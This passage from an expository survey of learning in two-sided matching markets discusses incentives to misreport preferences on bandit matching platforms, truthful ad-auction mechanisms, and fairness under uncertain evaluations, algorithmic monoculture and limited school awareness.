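3. Combine the results. If b beats a in some draws and a beats c in others, then b also beats c.

In the example, a student with a good lottery number has all three schools available and gets b. The method therefore ranks b first but does not rank a against c. Students may pay little attention to unlikely outcomes, so the method can also exclude the rarest sets of available schools, and a statistical test determines how many.

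Che and colleagues applied the method to high school choice in Staten Island, New York. Black and Hispanic students there attend programmes where the share of Black and Hispanic students is 26 percentage points higher than at other students' programmes. Abolishing all admission priorities would narrow this gap by about 2 points according to the method, but by only half as much if students' lists are treated as their true preferences. The second estimate misses students who would apply to a school once they had a realistic chance of admission.

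The method cannot correct every false list. If a residency applicant ranks a programme first because the programme demanded it, the choice has real consequences, so the method would treat it as a true preference. The method also recovers only what students thought they wanted when they applied, which may not be what would suit them.

### How learning creates new reasons to lie

In a repeated market, the list a player submits affects what people learn as well as whom they match with. The explore-then-commit platform fixes the trials in advance and uses the players' rankings only once, so the rankings don't affect learning. Liu and colleagues point out that the classical guarantee therefore still applies. On the UCB platform, each round's lists determine who samples which arm, and those samples shape later lists. Players may then gain over time from a lie that could not help them in a single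 round.

A player may be tempted to steer what others learn. In the three-by-three market, p3 can get stuck overrating a1, which leaves p1 with a2 instead of a1. Player p1 can change this by submitting the ranking a1, a3, a2, even though p1 likes a3 least. When a1 rejects p1 in favour of p3, p1 then goes to a3 instead of pushing p2 out of a2. Player p3 therefore keeps a1 for the round and can learn that it is worse than a3, after which p1 gets a1.

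Players may also leave exploration to others. Suppose two doctors share their records, and a new clinic opens that may be worse than the current one. Each doctor would rather read the other's results than try the new clinic, so both may claim to prefer the current one. If they do, neither learns whether the new clinic is better.

A third temptation is to exploit other players' errors. In the market with three employers, p2 earns 0.7 from their stable partner, a2, but would earn 0.9 from a1, who prefers p1. If p2 already knows this, p2 can stop exploring and list a1 first in every round, matching with a1 whenever p1 tries someone else.

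### What a deviator can gain on the UCB platform

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on such gains. Suppose all players but one rank the arms by their upper confidence bounds. Then the number of rounds in which the remaining player gets an arm better than their best stable partner grows at most logarithmically with time, whatever lists that player submits.

In any such round the matching is unstable, because the deviator has a better partner than any stable matching would give them. Suppose every blocking pair involved the deviator. By an earlier theorem, letting blocking pairs match one at a time in a suitable order leads to a stable matching. The deviator would never get a worse partner during this process, so the final stable matching would give them a partner better than their best stable one, which is impossible. Some honest player must therefore be in a blocking pair, and by the argument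 behind the platform's regret bound, this can happen in only a logarithmic number of rounds.

In the market with three employers, p2 can get a1 only when p1 mistakenly chooses a2 or a3. The bound limits this to at most about 1,740 of the first 10,000 rounds and 2,600 of the first million. Player p2 therefore gains at most about 350 on top of 7,000 over 10,000 rounds, and about 520 on top of 700,000 over a million.

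The limit is much less informative when there are several stable matchings, because it is measured only against the deviator's best stable partner. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a player who might end up with their worst stable partner by reporting honestly could do much better by deviating. In the three-by-three market, p1 can do much better. If p1 always submits a1, a3, a2, they miss a1 only when p2 or p3 receives it after wrongly ranking it above their own favourite, and each such round helps correct that error. With the gaps that Liu and colleagues simulated, the bound is about 33,000 such rounds in the first million. In their simulation of honest players, p1's regret against a1 grew in proportion to time.

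This lie also helps p2, who gets a2 more often, and hurts p3 very little. A rule that punished false lists could therefore make most players worse off. But p1 needs to know a lot to tell this lie, including their own preferences and how the arms rank the players.

### Stalling the exploration phase

Methods that wait for everyone to finish exploring give players another way to cheat. Under explore-then-Gale–Shapley, a player can keep exploration going forever by never signaling that they are ready. In the market with three employers, p3 has a reason to do this because they get a higher reward during exploration than from their stable partner, but it leaves p1 worse off.

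Kong and Li (2024), in *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility*, describe this problem and propose a method that does not wait for everyone. It also covers arms that can take several players at once, such as employers with several vacancies. In its centralised form, it works as follows:

1. Each player tries the arms still open to them in rotation until one is clearly the best, then reports it.
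2. The platform gives the player that arm in every round from then on.
3. An arm closes to a player once players it prefers have filled all its places. If the player had settled there, they go back to exploring the arms still open to them.

If p3 stalls now, p1 settles on a1 and p2 on a2, so p3 is left with a3. Kong and Li prove that if everyone else follows the method, no player can get a better final partner by misreporting. Naming the wrong arm is like lying in ordinary deferred acceptance, and delaying is like joining it late, which does not change the final matching.

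The regret bound is of order N · min(N, K) · C log T/Δ², where C is the total number of places. With 5 players and 100 arms with one place each, this is 25 times the explore-then-Gale–Shapley bound, although Δ covers fewer gaps in the new bound.

The guarantee covers only a player's final partner, so it does not apply to a player who stalls indefinitely and never has one. Suppose that in the three-by-three market p3 truly prefers a1, worth 0.9, to a3, worth 0.2. If p3 reports honestly, they end up with a3. If p3 never names a favourite, p1 settles on a1 and p2 on a2, but only a2 becomes unavailable to p3, because a1 prefers p3 to p1. In every three rounds, the rotation then gives p3 a1 once, a3 once and nothing once, for an average reward of about 0.37 per round, nearly double the 0.2 from honest reporting.

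Mirfakhar and colleagues use a different standard for markets with interviews. They call one side's policy incentive compatible if, when everyone follows the rules, the market converges to the stable matching that is best for that side. No player on that side could then get a better partner in another stable matching, but the definition does not rule out a player gaining by keeping the market unstable.

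### The price of exact truthfulness

All these guarantees allow some gain from lying. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, point out that people may lie even for small gains, and that someone who expects others to lie may gain more by lying too. They study what the platform gives up to make honesty exactly optimal in online advertising, where it can use payments. Each advertiser knows how much a click is worth to them, but nobody knows how often users will click on each ad. Each advertiser bids once, and the platform then shows one ad per round for T rounds. Honest bidding must be optimal whatever the others bid and whichever ads users would click.

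Babaioff and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a mechanism without randomness for two advertisers can meet this requirement only if it keeps exploration separate from the use of bids. If the clicks in a round can affect which ads the platform shows later, the bids must not affect which ad it shows in that round.

The reason is that honest bidding is optimal only if an advertiser's payment depends on how many clicks they would have received with a lower bid. Suppose the platform shows ads A and B 1,000 times each in a trial, and users click on A 10% of the time and on B 20% of the time. A's advertiser bids $3 per click and B's bids $1, so showing A is worth $0.30 and showing B is worth $0.20. The platform shows A from then on and charges $2 per click, the lowest bid at which A would still have won. It can calculate this price because the trial would have been the same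 at any bid. If it had used bids to decide which ads to try, a lower bid from A's advertiser might have led it to show B more often, and it could not know whether users would have clicked on B in those extra displays.

Separating the two makes learning slower. A trial of m rounds loses an amount of order m, and the remaining estimation errors lose an amount of order 1/√m in each of the T rounds. The two losses balance when m is about T^(2/3), so regret is also of that order. Ordinary bandit methods, which concentrate their trials on promising ads, achieve T^(1/2) in the worst case. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, truthfulness raises regret from 1,000 to 10,000. When one ad is clearly better, ordinary methods have only logarithmic regret, but a truthful mechanism with the best worst-case rate still loses nearly T^(2/3) on some of these problems.

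Devanur and Kakade, in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, independently found the same T^(2/3) rate for lost revenue with two advertisers. With more than two advertisers, Babaioff and colleagues' lower bound also requires that changing one advertiser's bid never switches a round from one rival to another.

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) shows that randomisation can bring regret back to order T^(1/2), ignoring logarithms, if honesty only has to be optimal on average over the mechanism's random choices. The mechanism occasionally lowers a bid at random, which provides the missing evidence about what a lower bid would have done. But payments then vary widely, and an advertiser who dislikes risk may care about more than the average.

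Another option is to ignore small losses. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (Narahari, 2017) achieves logarithmic regret without randomness by not counting losses from ads that are almost as good as the best. This makes the problem easier partly by changing how regret is measured. If losses of up to 0.01 per round are ignored, the uncounted loss over a million rounds could reach 10,000, as much as the T^(2/3) rate that the method is meant to beat.

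Designers can also require honesty to be optimal only within each round. In *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, Feng, Liaw and Zhou achieve regret of order T^(1/2) when advertisers care only about the current round. *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) defends this weaker standard by arguing that a fixed trial period makes little sense when users' queries keep changing. The standard is reasonable for an advertiser who bids rarely, but a large advertiser in thousands of auctions a day has much more reason to think about what the platform will learn from its bids.

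In *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, Kandasamy, Gonzalez, Jordan and Stoica drop the assumption in these models that participants already know their values, as advertisers know what a click is worth to them. Participants report a value only after experiencing what they were given, as a customer might after trying a cloud computing service. The benchmark is the VCG mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their presence causes others. The researchers measure regret separately for total welfare, the participants and the seller, and prove that the largest of the three must be at least of order T^(2/3). Their algorithm comes close to this rate, but honest reporting is only approximately optimal, though the approximation improves over time.

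Markets without payments can still separate exploration from reports, as the explore-then-commit platform does, but only by putting everyone through the same trials.

### Using neural networks to balance stability and truthfulness

Even without learning, no stable mechanism can be strategy-proof for both sides. *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (Ravindranath et al., 2021) uses neural networks to look for good compromises between stability and strategy-proofness. A network takes everyone's preference lists and produces a lottery over matchings. Its training penalises both blocking pairs and the gains participants could make by lying, and varying the weights on these penalties produces a range of mechanisms.

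The simplest alternative is to choose at random between existing mechanisms. Suppose deferred acceptance scores 0 for instability and 1 for gains from lying, while serial dictatorship scores 1 and 0. Choosing between them by coin toss scores 0.5 on both. In simulated markets, the networks found substantially better compromises than such mixtures.

These results come from simulated preferences, so they do not guarantee that a network will behave as well in a real market with different preferences. The networks also take the submitted lists as given, so they do not help people who are still learning what they want. Participants might also find them harder to trust. Many medical students misreported their preferences to the NRMP even though it explains its algorithm on its website and honesty is the best strategy under that algorithm. A network's rules would be much harder to explain, and its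 designers could say only that lying rarely gains much.

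## Fairness when preferences and merits are estimated

A mechanism that rewards honesty can still be unfair. Someone has to bear the losses while a platform learns, as p3 did when the platform ran both long trials at once. Even after the platform has learned, if there are several stable matchings, the one it chooses can favour one side. Programmes may misjudge applicants on whom they have poor data, and applicants cannot list programmes they have not heard of. These problems need different remedies, and solving one can make another worse.

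### Whether payments can reconcile stability with fairness

The UCB platform that Liu, Mania and Jordan analysed keeps pessimal regret low, but some players' optimal regret can grow in proportion to time. Cen and Shah worry that platforms could use this to excuse treating some users well and others badly. They show that the conflict can disappear if participants pay each other.

In their model, both sides are learning. In each round, participants report an upper confidence bound for every possible partner, and the platform runs deferred acceptance on the payoffs that these reports imply. A payoff is the reward from a match, minus any cost, plus any transfer from the partner. The platform has four aims:

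- Stability: in every round, no two participants would both get a higher payoff together, judging by the current reports.
- Low regret: everyone's optimal regret grows at most with the logarithm of time.
- Fairness: it never happens that some participants' optimal regret grows logarithmically while other participants' regret grows faster.
- High welfare: total payoffs are at least a fixed share of the highest possible total.

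Without costs or transfers, no platform can guarantee stability together with any of the last three. A market with two players and two arms shows why. The last column gives what each partner would receive if they split the value of their match equally.

| Pair | Value to player | Value to arm | Total | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1–a1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| p1–a2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
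| p2–a1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| p2–a2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

Without transfers, there are two stable matchings. One gives both players their favourites, and the other gives both arms theirs. If the platform always uses the same matching, the optimal regret of the side that doesn't get its favourites grows linearly with time, even if everyone already knows their own preferences. If the platform alternates between the two, regret grows linearly for all four participants. This is fair under the definition because nobody does better than anybody else.

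Cen and Shah's main solution is a balanced transfer, in which the partner who values the match more pays half of the difference to the other. Each then receives an equal share of the match's total value, so both rank the match by the same number. The两 partners in the pair with the highest total, here p2–a1, are each other's favourites, so every stable matching includes that pair. The same is true of the best pair among those who remain, so there is only one stable matching, and optimal and pessimal regret are equal.

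A single stable matching is not enough, because transfers can also disrupt learning. Cen and Shah prove that balanced transfers do not disrupt it, and that everyone's regret grows only logarithmically. Welfare, measured by the current reports, is at least half of the maximum, because each pair that forms can break up at most two pairs from the best possible matching, neither of which is worth more than the new pair.

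Part of this success comes from changing the benchmark. In the example, p1 is matched with a2 and gets a payoff of 0.70, but would have got 0.90 in the players' favourite matching without transfers. Over 10,000 rounds p1 earns 2,000 less but has no regret, because that matching is no longer stable with transfers.

The fairness definition also ignores how large the losses are, as long as they grow at the same rate. In the example by Xu and colleagues, p3 lost about nine times as much as p1 under one schedule, which still counts as fair because both losses were multiples of ln T. Cen and Shah's result therefore concerns who ends up with the better partner much more than how the losses from exploration are divided.

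### How plausible the conditions are

Balanced transfers require the platform to enforce an equal division. Suppose the four pairs create the same net values as in the earlier market with payments: 10 for p1–a1, 8 for p1–a2, 9 for p2–a1 and 4 for p2–a2. Equal division pairs p1 with a1 and p2 with a2, which leaves a1 with 5 and p2 with 2. But p2 and a1 could create 9 together, so p2 could offer 6 to a1 and keep 3, leaving both better off. The matching is therefore stable only if participants cannot bargain outside the platform. Subset Instability, which is calculated as if participants can bargain freely, would be 3.

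The rule also rewards people for understating how much they value a match. Cen and Shah leave strategy-proofness to future work. In the first example, a2 values p1 at 0.8 and pays p1 0.1. If a2 claims to value p1 at 0, the two still match, because p2 and a1 prefer each other. But p1 now pays a2 0.3, which raises a2's payoff from 0.70 to 1.10 and cuts p1's from 0.70 to 0.30.

In some markets, the price cannot depend on who is buying. A doctor may charge all patients the same fee, for example. Cen and Shah prove that suitable prices exist for such markets too, but without the welfare guarantee. If users' values all lie between −B and B, prices more than 2B apart would achieve fairness by making users' own tastes irrelevant. Whatever they had learned about the providers, all users would rank them from cheapest to most expensive, which would leave only one stable matching. The regret bound for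 users contains a term of 2B(L − 1), where L is the number of providers, which is about the spread that such prices would need.

A cost in effort or money does not resolve the original conflict if it is proportional to how much participants value a match. In the extreme case where the cost equals the full value, participants gain nothing from any match, so every matching is stable and the platform can choose whichever suits it. Cen and Shah conclude that staying on a platform does not show that people are satisfied with it.

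The conditions are most plausible for services such as private coaching, where a keen athlete can pay a reluctant coach more. They fit schools and residencies poorly, because neither sets a separate payment for each match and the theorems cover only one-to-one matching. Cen and Shah say that they are not recommending particular transfers and that effort or travel can sometimes take the place of money. But effort that benefits nobody else is not a transfer, because it does not compensate the partner.

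### Justified envy when merit is uncertain

An applicant has justified envy if they would rather be at a programme that took someone it ranks below them. The applicant and the programme then form a blocking pair, so in a clearinghouse, eliminating justified envy is mathematically the same as achieving stability, as Dai and Jordan note. Stability matters because people might otherwise leave, but an applicant with justified envy has a reasonable complaint even if they have nowhere else to go.

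It is harder to say whether a complaint is reasonable when the programme can only estimate merit. Devic, Kempe and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, start from the principle that nobody should be worse off because the mechanism is uncertain about them. They imagine drawing everyone's true merits from the estimated distribution, revealing them, and running applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. Let ℓ(x, k) be the probability that applicant x would then get one of their top k choices. A lottery over matchings is φ-fair if, for every x and k,

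probability that x gets one of their top k choices ≥ φ · ℓ(x, k)

Setting φ to 1 requires full fairness, and setting it to 0 requires nothing.

Suppose Alice and Bob both prefer job X to job Y, and their records imply a 60% chance that Alice is the better candidate for X. A fully fair lottery gives X to Alice 60% of the time and to Bob 40% of the time. If φ is 0.5, Alice must have at least a 30% chance and Bob at least 20%, and the organiser can allocate the other 50% as it likes. If Bob preferred Y, both would certainly get their first choice. An older approach, which only requires similar people to face similar odds, would allow a coin toss in that case, which could give both the job they wanted less.

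This market also shows that two reasonable ideas of fairness, avoiding justified envy and φ-fairness, can conflict. Suppose Alice's expected merit for X is higher than Bob's. Whenever the lottery gives X to Bob, Alice has justified envy according to the estimates, and she and X's employer form a blocking pair. To prevent this, the rule must always give X to Alice. Bob then has no chance of getting X, although he has a 40% chance of being the better candidate, so the rule is φ-fair only for φ = 0. No compromise satisfies both aims even partly unless the employer collects more data.

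Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2022) also find that stability can conflict with treating similar doctors similarly. The two are compatible if hospitals' preferences are fair and any two doctors count as either identical or completely different. When similarity comes in finer degrees, no algorithm in a natural class that includes Gale and Shapley's can guarantee both.

Drawing one set of merits at random and running deferred acceptance on it is an easy way to produce a fully fair lottery. Devic and colleagues also show how to use linear programming to find the φ-fair lottery that is best for the organiser. In a test on ratings from a Czech dating site, with 100 users on each side, their lottery achieved higher total ratings than mixing the random draw with the organiser's favourite matching, even at full fairness. People with different favourites compete less, so there can be several fully fair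 lotteries to choose from.

The method estimates the probabilities ℓ from a limited number of random draws, which could miss someone's small chance of deserving a top place, so it adds a little to everyone's probability. This weakens the fairness guarantee. With 100 people and the margin used in the experiment, a lottery designed to be fully fair is guaranteed only about half that level of fairness.

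A lottery may be hard to defend to someone who loses a career-defining place in one. Devic and colleagues reply that two similar applicants cannot both have the same place, so any rule without randomness must treat them very differently. School systems already use lotteries to break ties, but residency programmes would probably resist them because they are choosing colleagues. The lottery's fairness also depends on the estimates behind it. If an employer systematically underrates Bob, its estimates will give him too low a chance in the lottery.

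### Noisier evaluations of one group

Employers and colleges often know less about some groups than about others. *Statistical Discrimination in Stable Matchings* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) studies the effect of this difference when two colleges choose from the same applicants. The colleges give an applicant similar scores if both measure accurately, but their scores are only weakly correlated if the measurements are noisy. To isolate this effect, the model gives both groups the same distribution of scores at each college, so the groups differ only in how strongly the two colleges' scores are correlated.

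Suppose the two groups are the same size, each college has places for a quarter of all applicants, and each college is the first choice of half the applicants in each group. The table compares the extremes, in which an applicant's two scores are either identical or unrelated.

| Scores at the two colleges | First choice, either group | Unmatched, group 1 | Unmatched, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical for both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
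| Identical for group 1, unrelated for group 2 | 38% | 62% | 38% |
| Unrelated for both groups | 29% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, if one college rejects an applicant from group 2, the applicant has an independent second chance at the other. Applicants from group 1 get no second chance because both colleges give them the same score. The group with the noisier evaluations therefore gets more of the places.

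These second chances also raise admission cutoffs, which makes it harder for everyone to get their first choice. If the colleges learned to evaluate group 2 as consistently as group 1, the share of students getting their first choice would rise from 38% to 50% in both groups, but a larger share of group 2 would be left without a place. An accuracy improvement meant to help a poorly understood group could therefore hurt some of its members.

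The averages do not show the losses within group 2. If its scores are pure noise, its strongest member has the same 62% chance of a place as its weakest, whereas the strongest members of group 1 are certain of one. The result also depends on a shortage of places, since Castera and colleagues show that correlation makes no difference if there is room for everyone.

Noise without bias may be rare in practice. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025) models noise and bias together, and finds that when bias is severe relative to the number of places, one of the two institutions selects only from the advantaged group. Having a second institution to apply to helps applicants little if both institutions underrate the same people.

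In *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (2025), Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski extend the analysis to many colleges and groups, and to sources of correlation other than noise. In Chile's school system, 21.3% of disadvantaged students had sibling priority in 2023, compared with 15.6% of other students. This priority benefits students directly, and it also lowers the correlation between schools' rankings because it raises a student's standing at one school but not at the others. Optional admission tests can also make correlation differ between groups if some groups take them more often.

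The main findings stay the same, but for more than two colleges they depend on the assumption that higher correlation lowers cutoffs. Castera and colleagues prove this for symmetric markets and support it with simulations elsewhere. For regulators, auditing each college separately is not enough, because every college in the table ranks the two groups equally well on average, yet in the middle row the groups have very different chances of a place.

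### Many institutions using the same evaluation

Scores can also become more alike because institutions use the same software, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares a market where all firms share one noisy estimate of each applicant with one where each firm makes its own. In both markets, all firms want the same qualities, but applicants have different favourite firms.

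The table applies their model to a setting they also simulate, with 25 firms and places for half the applicants. Applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the error in each estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from -0.5 to 0.5.

| Applicant's true percentile | Shared estimate: any place | Shared estimate: first choice | Separate estimates: any place | Separate estimates: first choice |
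|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 60th | 60% | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 90th | 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 44% |

When firms share one estimate of each applicant, an applicant who meets the cutoff at one firm meets it at all of them and can choose their favourite. When each firm makes its own estimate, one good evaluation out of 25 is enough to get a place, but probably not at the applicant's favourite firm. So many applicants get a lucky evaluation that the cutoff rises, and applicants below the middle get no place.

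Sharing an estimate therefore helps weaker applicants, who can be hired through a lucky error. It also raises the share of applicants who get their first choice from about one in seven to one in two. It harms firms, which hire weaker applicants, and some strong applicants, whom every firm rejects because of the same error. The number of applicants left without a job stays the same because the number of jobs is fixed. For an applicant at the 60th percentile, the better system depends on whether they care more about getting their favourite job or getting any job.

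Separate estimates also favour people who can submit many applications. If the applicant at the 60th percentile applied to only five firms while everyone else applied to all 25, that applicant's chance of a place would fall from 98% to about 53%. With a shared estimate, a single application to their favourite firm would give them the same 60% chance as 25 applications. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions figures showing that students who submitted at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

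The advantage of separate estimates over a shared one depends on the kind of errors firms make. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg prove that if huge overestimates are common enough, a market with many colleges ends up choosing students at random. A student's outcome depends on their best evaluation, and when errors have such a long tail, the best of many evaluations reflects an extreme error more than ability.

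Both models also assume that institutions want the same things. If a hospital that needs Spanish-speaking residents adopted a general score, it would lose useful information, and applicants whose strengths suit that hospital in particular would be at a disadvantage.

Shared software could do more harm in residency selection, because programmes choose whom to interview before the match. Suppose ten programmes can each interview 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. If each invited the 100 whom the same tool scored highest, they would all interview the same people, and the other 900 would get no interviews. Programmes could then run out of candidates, as the third hospital did in Echenique and colleagues' example.

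*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies firms in this position, which must all choose their interviewees at the same time. It finds that welfare can improve greatly if firms consider one another's choices instead of all following the algorithm's recommendations. Residency programmes could do this by using preference signals to find good applicants whom others are likely to overlook.

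### Students who have not heard of the right schools

Even perfect evaluations cannot help a student get into a school they never considered. *Distributional Impacts of Centralized School Choice* (Lee and Son, 2023) estimates how much this matters in New York's high school match.

The city's school directory helps separate students' awareness of schools from their taste for them. Schools are listed alphabetically, which should not affect how much a student would like them, yet students are much less likely to apply to schools on later pages. The pattern is stronger among Black and Hispanic students, whose neighbourhood schools tend to be lower-performing and less selective. Treating these students' application lists as their true preferences would mistake lack of awareness for dislike.

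Lee and Son's model also uses the order of the schools that students did list, since not knowing about a school can keep it off a list but cannot change the order of the others. The model also allows for students misjudging their chances of admission. Lee and Son find that students are roughly honest in ranking the programmes they consider. The strategy-proofness of deferred acceptance works much as intended, but only for the options that students have in mind.

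In one set of estimates, about 3% of students would get one of their five favourite programmes if the city assigned them by neighbourhood, compared with about 28% under school choice. If students considered every programme, the share under choice would roughly double. Choice benefits Black and Hispanic students most, but they also lose the most from limited awareness of programmes. Schools' admission rules add to the inequality because they tend to place Asian and White students in the schools those students prefer.

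Little of this problem shows up as justified envy. Lee and Son estimate that the average student has justified envy at only about three of some 750 programmes. A stable matching would have none, but an official who looked only at this measure might still think the system was working well for everyone.

The simulated remedy is to recommend 30 programmes to each student, chosen using the model's estimates of what the student would like and which programmes they already know. The most effective version recovers 20–36% of the welfare that students lose through limited awareness of programmes. Unlike balanced transfers or lotteries, recommendations require no change to the matching algorithm, and families can ignore advice that does not suit them.

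The figure is a projection, however. Lee and Son cite evidence that information changes where New York students apply, but families might ignore many of the 30 recommendations. The estimates also depend on the assumption that a school's place in the directory affects only whether students consider it. If families also read a prominent position as a sign of quality, the model would misclassify some of their preferences as ignorance.

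Because the number of seats is fixed, a student who discovers a popular school may displace someone who already knew about it. The displaced student may have lost only an advantage from having better-informed parents, but they will still be worse off. The model is also least likely to find the right schools for students with unusual tastes, so the city would need to keep the full directory easy to search.
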